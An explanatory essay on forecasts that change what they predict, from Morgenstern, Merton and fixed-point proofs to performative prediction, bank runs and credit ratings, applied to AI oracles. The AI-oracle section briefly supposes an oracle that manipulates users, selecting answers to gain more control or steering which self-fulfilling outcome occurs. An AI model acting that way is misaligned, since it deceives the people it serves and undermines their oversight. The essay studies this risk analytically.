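# What economists learned about forecasts that move markets, applied to AI oracles

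## What makes a forecast change the thing it forecasts?

Many forecasts have no effect on what they predict. People use weather forecasts to decide whether to go hiking, when to irrigate a field or whether to leave town before a storm, but those decisions don't change the weather. An inflation forecast by a central bank's staff, however, guides the officials who set interest rates, and interest rates affect inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) uses these two examples to distinguish forecasting without feedback from forecasting with it.

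Since the 1920s, economists have studied forecasts that change what they forecast, and sociologists have done so since the 1930s. Computer scientists began studying them in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that influences the data people later use to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video, therefore displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. An AI system that answers questions about the future for millions of people could have the same effect on a much larger scale if those people act on its answers.

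### The basic terms

A forecast is *public* if the people whose behaviour helps decide the outcome know about it, and *private* if they don't. An analyst who concludes that a bank will probably fail and locks the note in a drawer has made a private forecast, which becomes public if a newspaper prints the note. Even a small audience can make a forecast public. The US Federal Reserve's staff write inflation forecasts for the committee that sets interest rates, and these forecasts are public in this sense because the committee can change inflation.

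Once a forecast is public, the outcome may depend on it. The *response function* R gives the outcome, R(p), that follows when the forecaster publishes p. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) built a toy model of imaginary companies whose investors and customers read profit forecasts. Each company's profit is 70% of what it would have been with no forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, R(p) = 4.2 + 0.6p.

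| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 6 | – |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 too low |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.2 | 1.8 too high |

If no forecast were published, the outcome would be exactly 6. Publishing a forecast of 6 changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong, while publishing a forecast of 10.5 makes the outcome exactly 10.5. A forecast p for which R(p) = p is a *fixed point*, and 10.5 is the only one for this company.

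It is also a *self-fulfilling forecast*, meaning that publishing it helps bring about what it predicts. Publishing a *self-defeating forecast* helps prevent the predicted outcome. In the usual example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a falling price, growers read the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never arrives. A traffic app's report of a clear road also defeats itself when drivers respond by filling the road. By this definition the forecast of 6 is self-defeating too, even though publishing it helped the company. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on the number and on how people respond to it, so the same readers can fulfil one forecast and defeat another.

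The last term, *calibration*, applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it rains on about 70 of 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as the basic standard of validity for a probability forecast. But calibration only compares forecasts with outcomes, so a forecaster who foresaw a run of bank failures and one who set them off could have the same excellent record.

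### What influence needs

A forecast affects its own outcome only if it reaches people who can influence that outcome, they believe it, and their response changes the result. If any of these steps fails, R is flat, meaning the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster publishes, and a public forecast does no more harm than a private one. In the company example, the 0.6 measures the combined strength of these steps. It would be nearer zero for a company with loyal customers and inattentive investors.

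A forecast cannot change what people do if it is kept secret from them or arrives after they have acted. For example, a warning of a wheat glut published after planting cannot change how much wheat growers have planted.

People stop believing forecasts when forecasters have a bad reputation. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harms that forecasting can do, one forecaster described how people who have seen inaccurate forecasts go on to dismiss reliable ones: "All forecasts get tarred with the same brush." But a forecast can move even people who privately think it is wrong, if they expect others to believe it. A depositor who thinks her bank is sound still has a reason to take her money out if she expects other depositors to believe a report that it is failing.

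Acting on a forecast may not change the outcome because too few people act (one grower who gives up wheat does nothing to the price) or because their reactions cancel out, as when some investors buy on the news and others sell. The outcome may also be beyond anyone's control, like the date of an eclipse. Forecasts can affect some natural events, though older writers said they could affect only social ones. Perdomo notes that climate forecasts shape policies that alter later weather.

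### Morgenstern's paradox and Merton's bank

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, gave one of the earliest full statements of the problem. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern spent time at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting business conditions from a set of "ABC" curves. He used the stay to write a book, published in Austria in 1928, on why such forecasting could not work.

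Better data and theory might in time have met several of Morgenstern's objections to economic forecasting. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, lists them: samples of economic data were too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and the processes behind the business cycle followed only loose laws. Leonard also finds that Morgenstern contradicted himself. Morgenstern's lasting objection was that an economist's forecast, unlike an astronomer's, can change what it predicts because people react to it. He wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

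Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is escaping from Professor Moriarty by train, and can ride to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should ride to Dover, and so on without end. An economic forecaster seems to be in the same position. If the forecaster allows for the public's reaction and publishes the adjusted figure, the public reacts to that figure and makes it false as well. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, say this regress first led people to think that correct public prediction of social events might be impossible.

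Morgenstern's analogy with Holmes and Moriarty supports his conclusion less than he wanted. Holmes survives only if Moriarty guesses wrong, so he has every reason to defeat any prediction Moriarty makes. Wheat growers change crops because it pays, not to prove the forecaster wrong, and they stop when it no longer pays. Their reaction therefore has a definite size, which a forecaster might learn to allow for. Morgenstern's word "impossible" was also too strong, because in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under fairly mild conditions some forecast exists that comes true after publication.

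Morgenstern was also thinking of reactions that push the outcome away from the forecast. Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert Merton described reactions that pull the outcome towards it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines a bank, the Last National, which is solvent and doing well in 1932. One Wednesday, depositors who have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent crowd in to withdraw their money. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so it cannot pay if enough depositors ask at once. The queues alarm other depositors, who join them, and by the end of Thursday the rumour is true. The rumour didn't need to come from an expert forecaster to have this effect, because depositors heard it, believed it, and reacted by making withdrawals that could break the bank.

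Merton's definition requires the belief to start out false. Later writers often drop that condition, and Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a reason for loosening it. Sometimes it is hard to say what was true before the belief had an effect. If the police charge an unruly crowd that they believe to be violent, and the crowd fights back, we may not be able to tell whether it was violent to begin with. Biggs asks what would have happened had the belief been different. The depositors' belief ruined the Last National if the bank would have survived had they trusted it. If its loans had already gone bad and it would have failed anyway, their belief was accurate rather than self-fulfilling.

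The two cases look the same to the people living through them, who expect the bank to fail and then see it fail. Merton spoke of "a reign of error" because the prophet can always cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) extend this complaint to automated systems, arguing that self-fulfilling predictions hide mistakes in how people make and use predictions. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* had a different worry, that someone who forecast an event correctly might be accused of having caused it. Nobody can settle either claim without some evidence about what would have happened without the forecast.

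### AI oracles

An *AI oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles as a way to make very advanced AI less dangerous. They worried that a system much more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future and might use it to pursue flawed goals. Preventing this in general had proved harder than researchers expected. A narrower approach was to limit what the system could do. An oracle cannot move money or run machinery, and people decide how to act on its answers.

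The three authors thought this might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Armstrong (2013) made both points a little more strongly. He called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, but warned that their users remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may come to depend on the system.

Even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. If it names a stock as likely to rise, investors may bid up the price. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by giving it as the answer. The oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". This is the problem Morgenstern and Merton raised, with a machine as the forecaster. A good record probably makes it worse, because the more often an oracle has been right, the more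 people will consult it and the more readily they will believe it. Human judgement, which was supposed to act as a check between the answer and the action, may weaken at the same time.

An oracle's forecast can change what it forecasts without the oracle manipulating anyone. People ask for a flood forecast so they can act on it, and if they leave the valley and nobody drowns, the forecast has served its purpose. This kind of influence is a by-product of informing people, and often the reason for informing them. A forecaster manipulates people when it chooses a forecast for its effect on them, as an analyst does by publishing a glowing forecast to push up the price of shares he owns. An AI system would be doing something similar if its training had led it to select answers that get its users to give it more control. Whether scoring a system on accuracy could produce such behaviour is a separate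 and harder question. The harm a forecast does is not a reliable sign of manipulation. A false rumour can destroy a bank without anyone having planned it, and a forecaster can manipulate people using only true statements, by choosing which ones to make.

Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. They want oracles to be consequence-blind, since an oracle that ignores its own effects has no incentive to exploit them. Its prediction can still affect the outcome, and that effect can make it wrong. For the company in the table, an oracle that ignored its readers' reactions would publish 6. To get to 10.5, a forecaster has to allow for those reactions, which it can do even if its only aim is to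 be right.

Awareness of consequences is therefore not in itself manipulation. Rubi and Johannes worry about it when more than one forecast would come true. They imagine a highly trusted oracle that has to predict share prices. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Both forecasts would be accurate, so something in the system other than accuracy must determine which one the oracle gives, and its users may not know what that is.

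## Can a public forecast change the outcome and still come true?

A public forecast can change the outcome and still come true if the outcome has limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved this for the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon proved it for elections the same year. Under these conditions, at least one forecast already accounts for the reaction it will cause, so a forecaster can publish it without the endless adjustments Morgenstern described.

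The proof is short. Most of the debate since then has been about whether its conditions hold, and whether a forecaster could ever find a number that would still come true after being published.

### A line across a square

Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote. Any quantity with an upper and a lower limit can be rescaled to fit this range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the proof as a drawing exercise. It starts with a square that has the forecast p along the bottom and the outcome R(p) up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains every point where the outcome equals the forecast.

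When the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than 0, so the graph of the response function R starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher than 1, so the graph ends on or below the diagonal. If R is continuous, meaning its graph can be drawn without lifting the pen, the graph must touch the diagonal at some point, where R(p) = p.

The proof needs outcomes to be bounded and R to be continuous. Without an upper limit on outcomes, R(p) = p + 1 would be continuous, but every forecast would be too low by one. If R were not continuous, it could jump across the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, without touching it.

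The drawing no longer works for several forecasts at once. The price of wheat, for example, may depend on the published forecasts for both wheat and barley, since farmers can switch between them. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon therefore used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. He proved that if a continuous rule sends each point of a solid, bounded region, such as a filled square or cube, to a point in the same region, at least one point stays where it was. If each point is a set of forecasts and the rule gives the outcomes after the public responds, a point that stays where it was is a set of forecasts that all come true.

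Simon was interested in election polls. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and a bandwagon effect adds 0.2 percentage points to her vote for each point a published poll shows her above 50%. Publishing 52% would then produce a vote of 52.4%, but publishing 52.5% would produce a vote of 52.5%. If voters rallied to the underdog at the same rate instead, a published figure of about 51.7% would come true.

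### A crop price

Grunberg and Modigliani's suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. Suppose farmers plant a crop in spring and sell it in autumn. In thousands of tonnes, the harvest is 6 plus the price farmers expect, and buyers take 30 minus twice the actual price. Buyers take the whole harvest when the price is 12 minus half the price farmers expected. If farmers expect whatever price P the forecaster publishes, the actual price is R(P) = 12 − 0.5P. *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* derives a similar downward-sloping line for any market with linear supply and demand.

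| Price farmers expect | Harvest | Actual price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (no forecast) | 16 | 7 |
| 7 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 14 | 8 |

Without a forecast, farmers expect a price of 10, plant too much and get 7. An economist who foresees this can forecast 7 and be right, as long as she keeps the forecast private. If she publishes it, farmers plant less and the price is 8.5. If she publishes 8 instead, the price is 8 and her forecast comes true.

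She could also find 8 by trial and error. If she publishes 8.5 the next year, the outcome is 7.75. If she then publishes 7.75, the outcome is 8.125, and each correction is half the size of the one before. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, suggested that many such endless chains of reactions add up to a finite total, as a power series can. Here, 7 + 1.5 − 0.75 + 0.375 − … = 8.

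The theorem does not depend on this answer to Morgenstern, though the philosopher Roger Buck thought it did. He took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting a false forecast eventually reaches a true one, provided the corrections converge. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". Suppose farmers responded three times as strongly, so that R(P) = 20 − 1.5P for prices around 8. A published forecast of 8 would still come true. But an economist who started at 7 and corrected her forecast each year would publish 9.5, then 5.75, then 11.375, getting further from 8 each time.

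A fixed point is *stable* if repeated forecasting and correction returns to it after a small error. The fixed point at 8 is stable in the first market and unstable in the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result in machine learning, where developers often retrain a model on data that its previous version has influenced. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single model if changes to the model affect the data weakly enough and the formula for scoring errors meets some conditions on its shape. If the effect is stronger, retraining may never settle.

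### How far people believe the forecast

Farmers might not fully trust the economist's forecast. Suppose they expect a price of 10 before she publishes, then move only halfway to her number. If she publishes 8, they expect 9 and the price is 7.5. The correct forecast is 7.6, because farmers who see it expect 8.8 and harvest 14.8 thousand tonnes, which buyers take at a price of 7.6. If farmers ignored her completely, the correct forecast would be 7, the same as the one in her notebook.

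Grunberg and Modigliani thought a forecaster could in principle learn how people react and allow for it. They concluded, in a passage that Rochberg quotes, that the major difficulties of social prediction lie in making a correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know every equation that governs the market and how far suppliers will believe her, so a correct forecast could exist without her ever finding it.

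In the crop market, even if she had no idea how far farmers trusted her, she could publish 7.6 and miss by at most 0.6, since the price would be 7 if they ignored her and 8.2 if they believed her completely. Misjudging her credibility matters more when people's reactions pull the outcome towards the forecast.

Palacio-Vera's own model separates these two kinds of reaction. Each person makes a yes-or-no choice based on a guess about what others will do. *Hermits* do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. *Trackers* do what they expect most others to do, like depositors deciding whether to join a run on a bank. After each round, people adjust their expectations to correct some or all of their error.

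If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, many different forecasts would come true, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. This no longer holds if people only partly believe the forecast. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster publishes 7/8, knowing that the outcome will be half of what she publishes. The outcome is 7/16, which matches her private forecast but not her public one. The 1954 theorem still applies, but the only forecast that comes true under this rule is zero.

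Palacio-Vera finds that with enough hermits, the forecaster doesn't need to know how far people believe her, because their own corrections bring the outcome to the same place whatever they first expected. Farmers resemble hermits, since planting pays best when others plant little. Suppose the economist publishes 8, and farmers move their expectations halfway towards it and then correct half of their error each year. The price is 7.5 in the first autumn, 7.88 in the second and 7.97 in the third. Her forecast misses this year's price but correctly predicts where the price is heading, which is a looser kind of accuracy than Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. Even this requires that the outcome has only one place to settle and gets there before conditions change. If everyone is a hermit and corrects the whole of each error, the outcome in Palacio-Vera's model swings back and forth for ever.

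### Forecasters who keep making mistakes

Rothschild (1964), in *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting*, studied what happens when a public forecast is only partly right. In a cobweb market, farmers plant according to last year's price, so a high price leads to a glut, then a low price, then a shortage. By Palacio-Vera's account, Rothschild found that perfect public forecasts let these swings die away if the market is stable, while imperfect ones keep both the price and the crop from ever reaching equilibrium. If the forecast is too high, the price ends up too low by half the error, so the price keeps moving for as long as the forecaster keeps making mistakes.

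Public forecasts can make a price steadier even if it never settles. *Effect of Public Price Forecasts on Market Price Variation* (Smyth, 1973) added random shocks to the cobweb model and found that the imperfect forecasts it considered reduced price variation. Suppose weather alone would give a crop's price a variance of 1. If farmers plant by last year's price, the variance rises to 1.33. If they instead believe a forecaster whose own random errors have a variance of 0.25, the price variance is only about 1.06. The forecaster reduces the variance as long as her errors are smaller than the ones farmers would make without her.

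Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, doubted that farmers would keep making such errors. If the whole industry expected 10, an outsider who knew better could profit by storing the crop, farming, or selling farmers a forecast. These opportunities disappear only when the industry's expectation matches the prediction of the relevant economic theory, which for this crop is 8. An economist who then published 8 would change nothing. Muth hypothesized that a public forecast has no substantial effect unless it contains inside information. That exception could be important for AI oracles, since people mostly consult them hoping to learn something they don't already know.

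Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question from one market to a whole economy, in which people exchange many goods under uncertainty. He required only that the forecast be statistically correct, meaning roughly that it gets the odds right, not every outcome. Such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

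This casts doubt on Grunberg and Modigliani's view that the world normally meets their conditions. It also conflicts with the common-sense view that more data improves forecasts. Jordan proved that correct forecasts can fail to exist, but not how often they do. Still, developers of an AI oracle would want it to use as much data as possible, so they cannot assume that the 1954 result applies to it.

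### Yes-or-no choices

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert attacked Simon's proof for treating votes as a continuous quantity, when the total can only change by whole votes. Barrow likewise insisted in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The economist Steven Durlauf had already written, in a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility*, that this objection completely missed the point. Simon replied to Aubert and was still writing about the problem years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

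Barrow is right that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when votes are whole numbers, but that alone causes little error. In an electorate of 1,000, vote shares move in steps of 0.1 points. If the true response to a forecast is a smooth curve rounded to the nearest vote, a pollster can publish the point where the smooth curve crosses the diagonal, meaning the forecast equals the result, and miss by at most 0.05 points, which is accurate enough for any poll.

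Simon's theorem covers people whose reactions change gradually with the forecast, so it doesn't cover a public in which many people change their minds at the same number. If 300 of the 1,000 voters would desert a candidate as soon as a poll put her above 60%, her vote would drop by 30 points at once. Only observation can show whether a particular public reacts gradually. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a similar point, arguing that the burden of Simon's proof is sociological and not really mathematical.

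### A forecast with no right answer

Imagine a bank that has a 60% chance of failing if nobody helps it. A regulator steps in whenever the published risk of failure is above 20%, and its help cuts the risk to 5%.

The regulator steps in if the forecaster publishes a number above 20%, which lowers the true risk from 60% to 5%, so no number she could publish is right. On the square, the line runs level at 60%, then drops to 5% as the forecast passes 20%, and so jumps over the diagonal. A private forecast of 60% would be correct, because the regulator wouldn't see it and would stay out. The difficulty comes entirely from publishing, which is the reverse of what Grunberg and Modigliani concluded.

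A jump doesn't always rule out a correct public forecast. If the regulator's help cut the risk only to 30%, a forecast of 30% would trigger the help and be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani called continuity a sufficient but not necessary condition.

The regulator could also remove the jump by acting gradually. Suppose it gave no help at a published risk of 15%, full help at 25%, and steadily more help in between. The correct forecast would be about 22%. The bank would then get only about 70% of the available help and have about a 22% risk of failing, when full help would have cut the risk to 5%.

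Many real decisions have thresholds like the regulator's. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors, who often decide which students get extra attention based on whether a predicted probability is below a fixed cut-off.

### Choosing the forecast at random

Perdomo handles the jump by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. This makes sense only if the forecaster has many cases. In the models of the 1950s, one central forecast affects one price or one election. A machine-learning system usually makes a separate prediction about each of many people or firms, so its users can ask whether the predictions are right on average.

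Suppose the forecaster faces a long series of banks like the one above. In 3/11 of cases, chosen at random, she publishes a risk just below 20%, say 19.9%, and in the rest she publishes one just above, say 20.1%. Out of every 11 banks, the regulator ignores 3 and helps 8. On average, 1.8 of the ignored banks and 0.4 of the helped banks fail. That makes 2.2 failures, or 20%, which matches the forecasts.

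An auditor who rounded these forecasts to the nearest whole per cent would find them calibrated, but one who kept the decimals would find that 60% of the banks at 19.9% failed, against 5% of those at 20.1%. The guarantees Perdomo works out cover checks that are continuous in the forecast, meaning they treat almost equal forecasts almost alike. For such checks, he shows that randomised forecasts can be calibrated as closely as one likes for any response function, however many jumps it has, as long as the outcomes are bounded.

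He also shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, which the 1954 proofs did not. The forecaster doesn't need to know R. One algorithm he uses keeps a running tally of past errors, giving most weight to cases where the forecast was close to the one being considered. A positive tally means similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative tally means they have been too high. The algorithm picks a forecast where the tally is zero. If the tally is positive for every forecast, it picks 1, and if the tally is negative for every forecast, it picks 0. This prevents errors from piling up in one direction, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

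With the banks, forecasts below 20% keep turning out too low and forecasts above 20% too high, so the algorithm's forecasts end up close to 20%. About 3 are slightly below it for every 8 slightly above. To turn this history into a forecasting rule, the forecaster picks one of her past rounds at random for each new bank and uses the rule from that round. Her calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, the same rate as when forecasts don't affect the data, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

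The method needs many similar cases and a public that keeps reacting in the same way. It could suit a system that assesses thousands of patients or loans. It is much less useful for an oracle asked about next year's election, which will happen only once.

### Correct on average and useless

The forecaster now has an excellent record, but she tells the regulator nothing, because she gives every bank about a 20% chance of failing. A random draw decides which banks get help, and it leaves three in eleven with a 60% chance of failing.

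She could score better by giving up on calibration and publishing 20.1% for every bank. The regulator would then help them all, and only 5% would fail. Her forecasts would be about 15 points too high, but their average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, would fall from 0.16 to about 0.07 because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all the banks survive.

Perdomo proves that the loss can be even larger. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% passes every continuous check, but her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Her average squared error is 0.25, the same as for someone who always answers 50% on coin tosses, and no forecast she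 could have made would have scored worse. Had she always published 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and her average squared error would have been 0.01. Always publishing 100% would have worked equally well.

The example depends on requiring forecasts to be exactly right. A forecaster who accepted an error of one percentage point could publish 0% or 100%. In the bank example, she would have to accept an error of 15 points, which is harder to justify.

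She could not tell from her record what she was missing. For yes-or-no events, Perdomo proves that forecasts which pass a suitable set of calibration checks are *performatively stable*, which means that no rival in the comparison group would have scored better on the data those forecasts produced. Suppose an analyst looks back at the banks and asks whether 25% would have been a better forecast than 20%. One bank in five failed, so 25% looks slightly worse. But if the forecaster had published 25%, the regulator would have stepped in every time and most of those banks would have survived. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers for this reason.

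Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as predict them accurately. This is uncomfortably close to manipulation, since the forecaster would be publishing 20.1% because it makes the regulator act. With the banks, at least, she could honestly give the regulator two conditional forecasts instead: a 60% risk if it doesn't intervene and 5% if it does.

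## If several forecasts would come true, which one gets published?

The regulator in the last example made every public forecast wrong, but depositors can make several forecasts right. Suppose the customers of a group of similar banks read a published risk of failure and withdraw money if it looks high. If the published risk is 20% or less, nobody reacts and 5% of the banks fail. As the published risk rises from 20% to 60%, withdrawals push the true risk up in a straight line from 5% to 95%, where it stays for any higher published risk.

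A forecast of 5%, 32% or 95% would come true if published. Suppose a forecaster publishes a first guess and then, each year, publishes the failure rate that her last forecast produced.

| Year | First guess 30% | First guess 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% |
| 6 | 5% | 95% |

On the sloping part of the line, the true risk rises by 2.25 points for each point on the forecast, so each correction more than doubles the distance from 32%. That fixed point is unstable, so a forecaster would stay there only if she hit it exactly. The other two fixed points are stable because the line is flat around them. Here, a five-point difference in the first guess leads to a 90-point difference in the share of banks that fail.

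Farmers could not have produced this pattern, because their response slopes downwards and crosses the diagonal only once. Several crossings require strong *strategic complementarity*, where each person gains by doing what others do. Between any two fixed points, the outcome must rise, on average, exactly as fast as the forecast, so a slope of 0.6, like the imaginary company's, is too low.

### Why a sound bank can have two futures

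*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows how a response this strong can arise among sensible depositors in a bank with no bad loans. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with numbers.

A hundred people have $1 each. They can put it into a project that pays $2 after two years but returns only $1 if they stop it after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and nobody can prove the need to an insurer. A bank can take all the deposits, invest them in the project and promise $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $32. The remaining $68 grows to $136, and each of the other 75 gets $1.81. Depositors accept a bit less than $2 if they can wait, in return for more than $1 if they need the money early.

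A depositor who can afford to wait now has to forecast how many people will withdraw early.

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | $1.81 | wait |
| 50 | $1.44 | wait |
| 60 | $1.16 | withdraw |
| 79 or more | nothing | withdraw |

If everyone expects fewer than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw, only 25 of the 100 do. If everyone expects more than that, all 100 try to, and the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them. Forecasts of 25 and of 100 withdrawals would therefore both come true for the same bank with the same assets. Merton's Last National worked like this, but Diamond and Dybvig derived the run from the deposit contract. They also found that a run leaves depositors worse off than if the bank had never existed. Without the bank, each would have had at least $1 for certain, but in a run they get $1 on average and risk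 getting nothing.

The bank could prevent runs by paying only $1 for early withdrawals, but then it would provide no insurance. It could also announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Anyone who waits then gets $1.81 whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to run and the bank never has to stop paying. This works only if the bank knows how many people will really need cash. Government deposit insurance doesn't require knowing that number, because the government can use taxes to honour its promise. The withdrawal limit and deposit insurance both change the response function rather than the forecast. They leave only one fixed point, so an alarming forecast can no longer cause a run.

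Without such a remedy, something has to move expectations across the tipping point. Diamond argues that this takes a signal that nearly all depositors see and believe that others see. A newspaper story that the bank is in trouble could be enough, even if many readers know it is false. Diamond and Dybvig list "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots" among the possible triggers.

### Sunspots

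Economists use "sunspot" for any random event that has no effect on what people want, own or can produce. Suppose depositors all believe that banks fail in months when astronomers count an odd number of sunspots. In an odd month they withdraw their money, and the banks fail. A forecaster who published a 95% chance of bank failures in odd months and 5% in even ones would be right every time.

In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), Cass and Shell asked whether sunspots could affect an economy of fully rational people who agree on the odds of a sunspot. They can't if everyone can trade insurance against sunspots beforehand. People dislike risk, and the total amount of goods is the same either way, so they trade until nobody's consumption depends on sunspots. But if some people are born only after the sunspots appear, they can't take part in that trade, and sunspots can then change prices and consumption.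 If people disagree about the odds, sunspots always matter, even when everyone can trade. Costas Azariadis had reached similar results in 1981, in a model more familiar to macroeconomists.

In Cass and Shell's simplest examples, the sunspot acts as a lottery that picks one of the outcomes already possible. In another of their examples, only one outcome is possible when people ignore sunspots, and at least one more is possible when they don't. *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987) studies a different economy, in which an irrelevant signal creates a new outcome only if people observe it differently. An AI system that gave each user a slightly different answer might therefore have effects that no single published number could have.

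A forecast is probably a better coordinating signal than a sunspot. Depositors need a shared theory to read anything into a sunspot count, while a published risk of 95% needs no interpretation. The forecast could coordinate them even if it contained no information about the bank.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Farmer and Bouchaud (2020) model an extreme case of self-fulfilment, where the true probability of an event is the average of what people believe it to be. If everyone adopted an oracle's number, any number from 0% to 100% would be correct. The model has no oracle, and people learn from events instead. They never come to agree, because newcomers with random opinions keep replacing some of them. They also can't read the true probability off a betting market, because prices weight each opinion by the wealth behind it, and much of the wealth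 belongs to people whose bold bets happened to pay off.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies face this problem in practice. A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay, and lenders often charge more when it falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported contracts with rating triggers, which are clauses that take effect when the rating changes.

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a rating agency that cares only about accuracy. A firm's owners keep paying its debts while that is worth more to them than walking away. A lower rating raises the firm's interest payments, so the owners walk away sooner. This makes default more likely, and so the lower rating is accurate. A higher rating can also be accurate for the same firm at the same time. Manso calls the most lenient set of accurate ratings "soft" and the harshest "tough".

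He finds them by repeated correction, much as in the table of bank forecasts. He starts with the most lenient ratings possible, works out when the owners would default, changes the ratings to match, and repeats. This always ends at the soft ratings, while starting from the harshest possible ratings always ends at the tough ones. In his main numerical example, bankruptcy costs come to about 10% of the value of the firm's assets under tough ratings and close to zero under soft ones. These figures are calculated from a model, and the example assumes that the firm's income tends to return to a long-run average. If income instead drifts at random, only one set of ratings is accurate.

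When several forecasts would each come true, an honest forecaster's numbers can also jump after a small change. Suppose bad loans gradually add to the risk at every bank in the first example, regardless of the published forecast, up to the same 95% ceiling. The low correct forecast rises from 5% to 20%, while the unstable one falls from 32% to meet it. After one more small loss, both disappear and the only correct forecast left is 95%. Manso uses this mechanism to explain what rating agencies call a "credit cliff", where a small piece of bad news leads to a downgrade of several grades or to immediate default.

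The agencies have struggled with this choice. In December 2001, days after the energy company Enron collapsed, Standard & Poor's explained why triggers typically didn't affect its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso replies that ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise identical firms will default at different times if only one has them. Standard & Poor's corrected its position in 2004. Moody's announced in 2002 that it would test whether firms could survive if their triggers went off. But a firm can fail that test and still deserve a good rating, because the good rating may keep the triggers from going off. Manso warns that such tests could lead agencies to pick the worst of the accurate ratings.

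Manso proposes that a firm pay its rating agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. The agency would still put accuracy first, but among equally accurate ratings it would prefer the one that keeps the firm alive. Agencies already earn their money in a similar way, and critics have long said that such payments buy flattering ratings. Manso accepts the concern and cites evidence that agencies favoured large issuers of mortgage-backed securities. His rule works only if the fee is small compared with what the agency would lose by being wrong.

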